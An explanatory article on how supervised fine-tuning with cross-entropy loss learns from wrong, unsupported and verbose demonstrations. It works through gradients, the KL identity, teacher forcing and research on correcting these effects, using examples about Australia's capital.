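# Supervised fine-tuning on flawed demonstrations: how cross-entropy training treats wrong and verbose answers

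## Demonstrations, fine-tuning and the ways a demonstration can be flawed

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a base model, a large language model already trained on a large body of general text, and train it further to reproduce example answers to prompts. A prompt with its example answer is called a demonstration, and the person or other model that wrote the answer is the demonstrator. The base model might continue a question in any number of ways, but after SFT the model answers it in the style of the examples. The training compares the model's predictions with the demonstrated words and uses no other information about the task, so the model also learns to reproduce any errors and padding in those words.

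### From next-token prediction to fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are words or parts of words. Given a prefix, meaning the prompt and every token after it so far, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Vocabularies are large: more than 100,000 tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

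$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits 3, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again.

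Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that the token that comes next in the training text receives a high probability. The resulting base model continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that what follows a question in ordinary writing may be an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important. A base model can produce any of these. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 before and after fine-tuning on instructions with answers. On 119 test tasks, the base model scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L, which measures how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer, and the fine-tuned model scored 39.9. The base model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop.

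Fine-tuning keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. Write the prompt and the demonstrated answer as one sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$. The cross-entropy loss for this demonstration is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $m_t$ is the loss mask, 1 for a token of the answer and 0 for a token of the prompt. Developers sum or average this quantity over many demonstrations and adjust the weights to make it smaller. The mask leaves the prompt in the prefix, so the model still conditions on the question, but training does not reward it for predicting the question. *Motif 3* (2026), another developer's technical report, has the rule in its exact form: a prediction contributes to the loss only if its target token belongs to an assistant response. The end-of-sequence token,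 which closes the answer, normally counts as part of that response, and so the model learns where to stop in the same way that it learns which word to use.

The choice of mask can distort a comparison. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares two kinds of demonstration for Bangla maths problems, a bare answer and an answer with its working. Models trained on either kind use the same mask, because otherwise the masking could cause a difference in results.

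If a demonstrator answers the question about Australia with "Sydney", the probabilities above give a loss of $-\ln 0.26$, or about 1.35, on that token. The loss on "Canberra" would have been about 0.35. Training lowers the loss on whichever answer is in the dataset, because the loss depends on the probability of the demonstrated token and not on whether the answer is correct. During training, the model also conditions each prediction on the demonstration's earlier tokens, never on text it has generated itself. This is called teacher forcing.

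Researchers in robotics and control called this kind of learning behaviour cloning before it was applied to language models. It is the simplest form of imitation learning. The learner receives records of what an expert did in each situation and fits a rule that predicts the expert's action. For a language model, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes its own answer, and a person or a program scores it. Goldberg points out that demonstrations supply only positive examples, so a careless demonstrator can mislead a learner just by leaving out important cases, whereas scoring a learner's own answers can reveal its mistakes.

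Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that maximising the likelihood of human text, or equivalently minimising cross-entropy, does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Their own demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Hired raters gave seven out of seven to 23 percent of these summaries, and to 20 percent of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such data.

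### Demonstrators and pipelines

Some developers hire people to write demonstrations. For *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), a collection for Polish language models, university graduates wrote prompts and answers by hand. Most had degrees in linguistics or other humanities, computer scientists handled the technical prompts, and an experienced annotator reviewed the results. This work is slow and expensive, and much of the field has moved to model-written answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a clear shift in application papers from 2023 to 2025 towards pipelines that combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with model-generated answers as the dominant material.

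A model can be fine-tuned on demonstrations it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues started from 175 handwritten tasks, had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 new instructions and 82,000 worked examples of them, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for the maths part of an Indian engineering entrance exam, the developers also checked the answers. The model wrote four solutions to each question, and the developers kept only those whose final answer matched the answer key. This left about 350,000 solutions to some 100,000 questions.

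For a view of a whole pipeline, the Allen Institute for AI is the most useful developer to read, since it publishes its data along with its models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters in three steps: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering, and an extension to long documents. Supervised fine-tuning came next. After it came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier, a procedure that checks answers, scores what the model writes. Of the roughly 56 days that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took, the base model used about 47. The border between base model and fine-tuned model is less sharp than the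 list suggests, because the team deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the midtraining data too. (A reasoning trace is the written working that a model produces before its final answer.)

The larger version of the fine-tuning set for the Olmo 3 reasoning models holds about 2.27 million examples. Other models wrote most of the answers, chiefly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The Olmo team checked some subjects more thoroughly than others. For one large set of Python problems, it ran each solution against test cases written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with precise formal constraints, it kept only answers that passed a verifier. The check was weaker for the largest block, about 753,000 maths examples that make up a third of the total. There the team required each reasoning trace to be complete, but it describes no comparison with an answer key.

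That stage contributes much of the model's final performance. On AIME 2025, a set of American competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference training and reinforcement learning, including a prolonged final run, raised the score to 78.1 percent.

The pipelines of 2026 mostly keep this order, with variations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning as the first stage after pretraining, to give the model foundational abilities such as reasoning, conversation and software engineering. For its V4 models, DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate specialist for each domain and improves it by reinforcement learning. It then trains a single student to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on text the student generates. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a round of fine-tuning follows reinforcement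 learning to close gaps found in testing, and for the largest model that round used 330 billion tokens. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning twice, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), with the second round of fine-tuning using the best outputs of the model produced by the first two stages. Whatever the order, flawed demonstrations can enter at each round of imitation, and a later stage that scores answers may or may not remove what the model learned from them.

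### Four kinds of flaw

The simplest flaw is a false answer. For example, a demonstration might pair the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answer "Sydney", when the capital is Canberra. The answer is fluent, short and in the right format, so the error can't be detected from its form.

A correct demonstration can also cause trouble if the model has no basis for the answer. For example, a demonstrator might look up the opening year of a village library in the parish records and correctly write "1931", when no text in pretraining mentioned the library. Goldberg argues that the model can either memorise this one fact, which is harmless but of little use, or learn the general habit of giving a definite year when it has no information, which amounts to training it to make things up. The same demonstration may therefore be sound for one model and unsound for another, depending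 on what each learned in pretraining. Goldberg adds that copying a stronger model's answers invites this problem, since the two models have probably picked up different facts.

An error may occupy a small part of a long reasoning trace. Suppose a trace computes 17 × 24 in three steps: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and 340 plus 68 is 418. The plan and both multiplications are right, but the sum should be 408. The loss is computed token by token, and most of this trace is correct arithmetic. Developers usually discard such traces because the final answer is wrong, a practice that *Shape of Thought* (2025) calls into question.

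A demonstration can also contain only true statements but be longer than the question needs. Asked for Australia's capital, a demonstrator might open with a paragraph on the country's size and climate, name Canberra in the fourth sentence, explain the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, and close by offering further help. The right length depends on the task and partly on taste. Stiennon and colleagues treat the length of a summary as a trade-off between brevity and coverage, and they kept only human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would interfere less with their judgements of quality. Ettinger and colleagues made avoiding excessive verbosity one of their aims for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without a reasoning trace.

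The four flaws can overlap, and a long answer may well be false too. They also differ in how easily a developer can find them. Checking against an answer key will catch "Sydney" and 418, but not the library's opening year or the rambling answer about Canberra, since both contain the correct answer.

### How often public datasets are wrong

Wang and colleagues checked their GPT-3 data by drawing 200 instructions at random and having one author label one instance of each. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58 percent, and all parts of the example were in order in 54 percent. Many of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least in the proper format. Fine-tuning on this dataset raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9, so the high error rate evidently did not prevent the model from learning to follow instructions.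 The comparison with GPT-3 before fine-tuning does not show whether the model would have learned more from a clean version.

A more recent measurement than the one for GPT-3 concerns harder material. NuminaMath is a public collection of about 860,000 maths problems with solutions. Some 62,000 of these are synthetic, generated from seed problems at the level of the American competitions AMC and AIME. In *Heimdall* (2025), researchers trained a verifier model of the same name to judge whether a solution is correct, and ran it on 8,192 randomly drawn synthetic problem-solution pairs. Heimdall judged each pair eight times, giving 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, for a total between 0 and 8. It judged nearly half of the sample incorrect with high confidence. The researchers checked ten of the pairs with a total of 0 by hand and found that Heimdall was right about all of them.

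In one of the faulty pairs, the problem is to find the probability that a rabbit hopping at random on a rectangular board leaves by the top or bottom edge. None of the five answer options is correct. The solution treats a point inside the board as if it were on the top edge, uses the resulting wrong value in its equations and reaches 17/24, which is one of the options. A model fine-tuned on this pair would learn to reproduce a confident derivation of a wrong answer.

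The estimate is somewhat uncertain because ten correct verdicts don't rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms. If Heimdall were wrong about a quarter of the pairs it scored at 0, it would still get ten right in a row about one time in eighteen. The hand check also left out the pairs with high totals, which may include faulty solutions. However, separate evidence also suggests that this synthetic portion is flawed. NuminaMath's developers found in an ablation, a training run with part of the data removed, that it slightly hurt performance, and they planned to drop all synthetic problems until they could reliably generate good ones. The figure of nearly half applies only to this portion, which is about 7 percent of the collection.

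## What one training step does to a wrong answer

Training applies the same arithmetic to a faulty demonstration, such as the solution to the rabbit problem, as to a sound one. It computes how the loss would change with a small increase in each logit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For a single token, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The gradient on the logits

Take one position in a demonstrated answer and call the demonstrated token $y$. The loss at that position is $-\log p_y$. Writing out the softmax gives

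$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Now differentiate with respect to the logit $z_j$ of any token $j$ in the vocabulary. The term $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ if $j$ is the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise. The logarithm contributes $e^{z_j} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is the probability $p_j$ again. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

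where $\mathbf{1}[j = y]$ equals 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient. The demonstrated token's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same expression by the chain rule, and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows the single-token case through to the change in the logits after one step.

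The formula depends only on the model's probabilities and which token was demonstrated. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the demonstrated token as a "one-hot" target, a distribution with probability 1 on that token and 0 on all others. The paper points out that fitting such a target implicitly assumes that every token in the dataset is ideal and the only correct choice. This assumption fails when a token is false, and also when a true token has equally good alternatives.

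### Canberra and Sydney

Suppose the next word in the answer is the name of Australia's capital, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05. The demonstrator wrote "Sydney". The loss is $-\ln 0.25$, or 1.39. The gradient is 0.70 for Canberra, $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$ for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne.

A step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, lowers Canberra's logit by 0.70, raises Sydney's by 0.75 and lowers Melbourne's by 0.05. The softmax then gives Sydney a probability of about 0.57. The table compares this step with the one the model would have taken if the demonstrator had written "Canberra".

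| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Change in logit, target Sydney | −0.70 | +0.75 | −0.05 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Change in logit, target Canberra | +0.30 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

After the training step, the model usually answers "Sydney", although it usually answered correctly before. Its loss on the demonstration has dropped from 1.39 to 0.56, which looks like progress on a chart of training loss.

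With Canberra as the target, the push on the target's logit is only 0.30, because the model already gives Canberra a probability of 0.70. The push towards the false answer, Sydney, is two and a half times as large. The gap widens as the model's knowledge improves. If the model gave Canberra 0.98 and Sydney 0.01, the pushes would be 0.02 and 0.99. The push shrinks as the demonstrated answer becomes more probable. A second step towards Sydney, starting from 0.57, would have a push of 0.43 and raise the probability to about 0.74.

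The size of the push measures how unexpected the token was. If the model had wrongly favoured Sydney at 0.70, with Canberra at 0.25, and a careful demonstrator had corrected it with "Canberra", the push would also have been 0.75. Fine-tuning needs this property to correct a model's mistakes. Xie and colleagues point out that a low probability on the demonstrated token may reflect a doubtful label or a gap in the model's knowledge that fine-tuning should fill. A developer can't tell which from the probability alone.

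### From logits to weights

No one adjusts logits directly in practice. Training changes the weights, and the logits follow. By the chain rule, the gradient on the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_j \left(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]\right) \nabla_\theta z_j$$

The factor in brackets comes from the loss, while $\nabla_\theta z_j$, which describes how each logit responds to each weight, comes from the network and would be the same under any loss. The comparison between 0.75 and 0.30 therefore holds only for the logits. A false answer that pushes two and a half times as hard on the target's logit need not move the weights two and a half times as far. For instance, the pushes on the three cities' logits add up to zero, so a weight that raises all three equally receives no gradient from either answer. AdamW, a common optimiser, also rescales the update to each weight according to the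 size of that weight's recent gradients, and many developers cap the overall size of the gradient.

The network also determines how far a false answer spreads to other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula for this, building on work by Ren and Sutherland from 2024. If the model trains on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the log-probabilities of its answers to another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

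$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient on the logits, as derived above. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the logits for the two prompts depend on the weights. The matrix $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The approximation holds for small steps, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it only to the first token of an answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, extends the same split to answers of many tokens.

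A demonstration that gives Sydney as Australia's capital may thus also change the model's answer to "In which city does Australia's parliament sit?" If $\mathcal{K}$ is close to zero for the two prompts, the second answer hardly changes, but if it is large, the model also becomes more likely to answer Sydney to the second prompt. The loss function doesn't determine which happens, so finding out requires experiments.

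### Where training ends up

One demonstration pulls the model towards one answer, but a large dataset may contain several answers to the same question from demonstrators who disagree. Let $q(v)$ be the share of demonstrators who write token $v$ after a given prefix. The average loss over all of them is

$$-\sum_v q(v) \log p(v) = \underbrace{-\sum_v q(v) \log q(v)}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

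The two sides are equal because the $\log q(v)$ terms cancel. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, a measure of how much they vary, and training can't change it. The other quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The loss is lowest when the model reproduces its demonstrators' frequencies, errors included. If seven in ten demonstrators name Canberra as Australia's capital and three in ten name Sydney, the optimal probability for Sydney is 0.3. At that probability, the gradient from each Sydney demonstration pushes Sydney's logit up by 0.7, and each Canberra demonstration pushes it down by 0.3. These effects cancel because there are seven Canberra demonstrations for every three Sydney ones.

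The average loss at the optimum is 0.61. The model with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.67. A much more accurate model, with 0.99 on Canberra and 0.005 on each of the other cities, has an average loss of 1.60. Training on these demonstrators' answers would make that model less accurate.

Training approaches the minimum if the model is flexible enough and trains for long enough. Most prompts in a fine-tuning dataset occur once, with a single answer. For such a prompt, the minimum puts a probability of 1 on whatever the demonstrator wrote. How close the model comes depends on the number of passes over the data and on what it learns from similar prompts. The answer a user sees also depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding would still produce "Canberra" when Sydney has a probability of 0.3.

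A statistician might object that log loss ought to favour a truthful model, because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which people use to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what then happened. She minimises her expected penalty only by stating the probability she believes.

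The property does hold in fine-tuning, as the KL identity proves, but it applies to the event being predicted, which in SFT is the next token the demonstrator wrote. A model that gives Sydney 0.3 is perfectly forecasting its demonstrators. Similarly, a forecaster scored against a thermometer that reads two degrees too high does best by forecasting two degrees too high. If the demonstrators are reliable, predicting them is nearly the same as answering correctly, and the objection is right about the result, but the property gives no protection when the demonstrators are wrong.

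### Why a loss curve does not reveal false answers

A wrong answer can be hard to see in the average loss per token, which developers plot to follow a training run. If two 20-token answers about Australia's capital differ only in the name of the city, and the model finds the other 19 tokens equally likely in both, their losses differ only on the city, where the loss is 1.39 for Sydney and 0.36 for Canberra. That difference of 1.03 is about 0.05 per token when averaged over 20 tokens, and would be about 0.002 in a 500-token answer. If one demonstration in ten contained such an error in a 20-token answer, the average for the whole dataset would shift by about 0.005, which ordinary variation in wording could easily hide.

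Held-out demonstrations, which developers keep out of training to test the model, don't solve the problem if they come from the same demonstrators. They contain the same kinds of error, so a model that has learned those errors gets a lower loss on the held-out demonstrations than a model that has not.

An error can also produce exactly the same loss as a harmless choice of words. Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.70 and "big" 0.25, and the demonstrator wrote "big". The loss is 1.39 and the push is 0.75, the same as for "Sydney". This example illustrates the criticism by Stiennon and colleagues that likelihood does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing between synonyms. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) repeat the criticism in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* and give it as a reason to train on human judgements of quality.

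Stiennon and colleagues also found evidence that the distinction matters in practice. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human comparisons between summaries, and raters preferred its summaries to those written by Reddit users 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the users' summaries. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the smaller model also learned from tens of thousands of human judgements that the larger one never received. Length also plays a part, accounting for about a third of the gap in a similar comparison between two 6.7-billion-parameter models.

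### Answers that nobody demonstrated

The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among the tokens the demonstrator didn't write. Suppose the prompt is "Name one of Australia's two largest cities", to which "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are both correct answers, and the demonstrator wrote "Sydney". One model gives Sydney 0.60, Melbourne 0.39 and Canberra 0.01, and another gives Sydney 0.60, Melbourne 0.01 and Canberra 0.39. Both have a loss of 0.51, but sampling from these probabilities produces a wrong answer 1 percent of the time with the first model and 39 percent with the second.

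The gradient acts on the remaining tokens only according to how probable they are. In the model that is often wrong, it lowers Canberra's logit by 0.39, which helps. In the model that is nearly always right, it lowers Melbourne's logit by 0.39, even though it is a correct answer.

One might expect a large dataset to sort this out. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, construct a case in which it does not, even though every demonstration is correct. Each question has three possible answers, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Answers 1 and 2 are correct and answer 3 is wrong. The demonstrator picks 1 or 2 with equal probability. The learner may choose among the following models:

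- a uniform model, which gives the three answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 on every question;
- a family of "guessing" models, each of which has a favourite answer, 1 or 2, for every question, and gives 5/8 to the favourite, 1/8 to the other correct answer and 1/4 to answer 3.

The family contains a guessing model for every possible pattern of favourites. The uniform model is identical to the demonstrator and never makes a mistake, while every guessing model is wrong a quarter of the time on every question.

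If the training set contains one demonstration per question, then whatever answers the demonstrator gave, some guessing model assigns each of them a probability of 5/8, for a loss of 0.47. The uniform model assigns each of them 1/2, for a loss of 0.69. Minimising cross-entropy therefore selects a guessing model. More data doesn't help as long as the questions don't repeat, and for a training set of any size, repeats are unlikely if the pool of questions is large enough.

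The failure depends on each question having only one demonstration. If each had two, the demonstrator would give both answers about half the time, and a guessing model would then have to assign one of them a probability of only 1/8. Its average loss would rise to 0.87, above the uniform model's 0.69. The condition is realistic because fine-tuning datasets often have one answer per question.

The construction leaves out any model that gives the demonstrated answer probability 5/8 and the other correct answer the remaining 3/8, though a neural network could learn something like it. The example proves that low cross-entropy on correct demonstrations doesn't guarantee correct answers, but it doesn't show how often real networks fail this way.

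### Copying a demonstrator and matching its accuracy

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, had already found failures of this kind in a more general setting. They treat a whole answer as a single choice and show that whether a learner can become as accurate as its demonstrator depends on what one assumes to be simple.

Suppose first that the demonstrator's behaviour is simple, in the sense that the complete rule by which it distributes its answers belongs to a known, finite class $\Pi$. Choosing the member of $\Pi$ with the lowest cross-entropy then works well. If the demonstrator is always correct, then after $m$ demonstrations, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner's accuracy falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

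$$\frac{6 \log(2|\Pi| / \delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidate rules, 10,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the shortfall is at most about one percentage point.

Joshi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption. A maths problem may have millions of valid solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and how particular people choose among them could be much more complicated to describe than what makes a solution correct. They therefore assume only that the rule separating correct from incorrect answers belongs to a known, finite class, and show that minimising cross-entropy can fail under this weaker assumption.

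In a small example, one question has 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct under the true rule and 10 under a rival rule, with only one answer in common. The learner must choose between two models, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that one of the rules accepts. The demonstrator always gives the shared answer, which has probability 1/11 under the true rule's model and 1/10 under the rival's. Cross-entropy training therefore selects the rival model, which is right only one time in ten, and more demonstrations don't change this. With more answers and the same design, the selected model's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

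In this case neither model describes the demonstrator, who always gives the same answer. Joshi and colleagues also consider a learner that may choose any distribution over the answers a candidate rule accepts, so the demonstrator's behaviour is among the options. Suppose that only answer 0 is ever correct, the rival rule accepts both 0 and 1, and all demonstrations are 0. To minimise cross-entropy, the model must answer 0 on the training questions, but its answers to other questions don't affect the training loss. A model that answers 1 on all other questions therefore achieves the minimum, and it is nearly always wrong if nearly all test questions are new. This failure is weaker than the one with 20 answers, because a model that always answers 0 achieves the same minimum, and a network trained only on 0 would probably do the same.

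Their discussion also includes an extreme case relevant to the KL identity, in which every answer to every question is correct. A learner then needs no data to be perfectly accurate, but it still can't reproduce the demonstrator's distribution over infinitely many questions from any finite number of demonstrations. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches that distribution, so the training objective can be far harder to achieve than the accuracy a user wants.

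Joshi and colleagues propose a different learner, which keeps a weight for every candidate rule of correctness. For each question, it gives the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight. It then discards every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer and, among the remaining rules, doubles the weight of those that reject its own answer. If the demonstrations are always correct, the number of mistakes this learner makes is at most $\log_2$ of the number of candidate rules, which is ten for 1,024 rules. But a direct implementation would have to store a weight for each rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model that represents them. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

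### A penalty on spread-out probability

Dhanakshirur and colleagues look for a correction that fits into ordinary fine-tuning. In their three-answer example, the faulty models spread their probability over three answers and the good model over two. Ideally the loss would include a penalty for the number of answers with a probability above zero, but that number changes in jumps, so a developer can't minimise it by gradient descent. They use entropy as a smooth substitute. For an answer of $T$ tokens the loss becomes

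$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ -\log p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) + \lambda H\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{prefix})\big) \Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the uniform model has an entropy of 0.69 and each guessing model has 0.90. The penalty makes up for the guessing model's advantage in cross-entropy once $\lambda$ is above about 1.08, and the learner then chooses the model that is never wrong.

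They tested the loss on three benchmarks with Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems, MBPP contains short Python tasks, and MATH contains competition maths problems. The training sets were small, with 1,000 problems each for GSM8K and MATH and 300 for MBPP. The table gives the accuracy with plain cross-entropy and with the best penalty, under both greedy decoding and random sampling at a temperature of 0.8, which slightly favours the more probable tokens.

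| Benchmark | Model size | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 49.1% → 58.2% | 38.3% → 57.3% |
| MBPP | 1.5 billion | 52.7% → 57.1% | 42.2% → 52.4% |
| MATH | 7 billion | 42.0% → 47.2% | 37.0% → 46.8% |

The best penalty strength $\lambda$ varies by task. On GSM8K, accuracy under greedy decoding was still rising at $\lambda = 8$, the highest value tested. On MBPP, it peaked at $\lambda = 1$ and had fallen almost to its starting level by $\lambda = 6$. These best values come from the same problems as the reported scores, which makes the penalty look slightly better than it is, and the MBPP and MATH test sets contain only 200 problems each. Still, every penalty strength in the main experiments did better than plain cross-entropy on all three benchmarks.

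It is less clear whether the gains arise for the reason the theory gives. The theory concerns the probability a model places on wrong answers, and sampling measures this most directly. The gains under sampling are indeed about twice as large. But the penalty also makes the model's distribution more sharply peaked. Sampling from a peaked distribution resembles sampling at a lower temperature, which can raise accuracy without changing which answers the model prefers. Greedy decoding avoids this problem, but, as Dhanakshirur and colleagues acknowledge, it is almost insensitive to how a model distributes probability among the answers it doesn't produce, so the example with three answers doesn't explain the improvement under greedy decoding.

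The formal guarantee doesn't explain it either. It applies to a family of penalties that approach a literal count of possible answers as the training set grows. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested three penalties on GSM8K that are closer to a count than entropy is. The one nearest to entropy worked about as well as entropy itself. The two nearest to a count brought little or no reliable gain over plain cross-entropy, and in one case accuracy fell from 47 to 19 percent. They explain that the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the guarantee would take effect only with unrealistically large training sets.

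The gradient of the penalty suggests another explanation. The derivative of the entropy with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \left(\log p_j + H\right)$$

so minimising the entropy raises the logits of tokens that the model already considers likely and lowers the others. In the running example the entropy is 0.75. The penalty raises Canberra's logit by $0.27\lambda$ and lowers Sydney's by $0.16\lambda$, while the false demonstration raises Sydney's by 0.75. Once $\lambda$ is above about 4.7, the penalty outweighs the demonstration, and Sydney's logit falls. The penalty thus protects what the model already believes. It would protect a false belief against a correct demonstration in exactly the same way.

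Some of the gain may therefore come from preserving abilities that the Qwen models had before this round of fine-tuning. Scores from that stage would help test this, but Dhanakshirur and colleagues give none. In a control, they trained the model to write only the final number for each GSM8K problem, so each question had one correct answer. Their theory predicts that the penalty won't help in this case. Accuracy with plain cross-entropy was 11.2 percent, small penalties made no reliable difference, and at $\lambda = 8$ accuracy fell to 5.6 percent. They take this as support for their account. The result also fits the explanation that the penalty preserves earlier abilities, since strengthening a model's existing preferences would do little to help when it is wrong nearly nine times in ten.

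## Teacher forcing: what the loss can and cannot see

The calculations so far covered a single token or treated a whole answer as one choice. Real answers have many tokens, and each token becomes part of the prefix for the next. In fine-tuning, that prefix always comes from the demonstration, even where the model would have written something else. This method is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), credit it to Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989), but Pearlmutter's technical report *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, dated 31 December 1988, already lists teacher forcing among its extensions of a basic training method.

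### Training and generation, token by token

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the demonstrated answer and $\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2, \dots$ the answer that the model generates. The cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, while generation draws each token from

$$\hat{y}_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1})$$

The two formulas use the same model and differ only in the prefix. Suppose the demonstrated answer to the question about Australia's capital is "The capital is Sydney, which hosts Parliament House", with each word and punctuation mark counted as one token. The model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70 and Sydney 0.25, and uses greedy decoding.

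| Step | Prefix in training | Target in training | Prefix in generation | Token generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The capital is | Sydney | The capital is | Canberra |
| 5 | The capital is Sydney | , | The capital is Canberra | . |
| 6 | The capital is Sydney, | which | The capital is Canberra. | end of sequence |
| 7 | The capital is Sydney, which | hosts | | |

At step 4, the loss is high because the model gave "Sydney" a low probability. Training then continues with "Sydney" in the prefix, although the model would have written "Canberra". Because the demonstration supplies every prefix in advance, a transformer can compute all the predictions in one parallel pass. Generation needs a separate pass for each token, since each prefix includes the token just generated. Teacher forcing is therefore much faster than any method in which the model writes its own answers during training.

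### A false statement and its continuation

The loss on the false part of this answer splits into two terms:

$$-\log p(\text{Sydney} \mid \text{The capital is}) \;-\; \log p(\text{, which hosts Parliament House} \mid \text{The capital is Sydney})$$

Minimising the first term makes the model more likely to name Sydney. Minimising the second makes it more likely to back up the claim once "Sydney" is on the page. (Sydney does have a Parliament House, but it belongs to the state of New South Wales. The federal parliament sits in Canberra.)

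The second effect can be larger. Suppose the model gives "Parliament" a probability of 0.02 after "The capital is Sydney, which hosts", because texts about Sydney more often mention other things. The loss on "Parliament" is then 3.91 and the push on its logit is 0.98, compared with 1.39 and 0.75 for "Sydney". The strongest push in the sentence would go to a token that supports the error.

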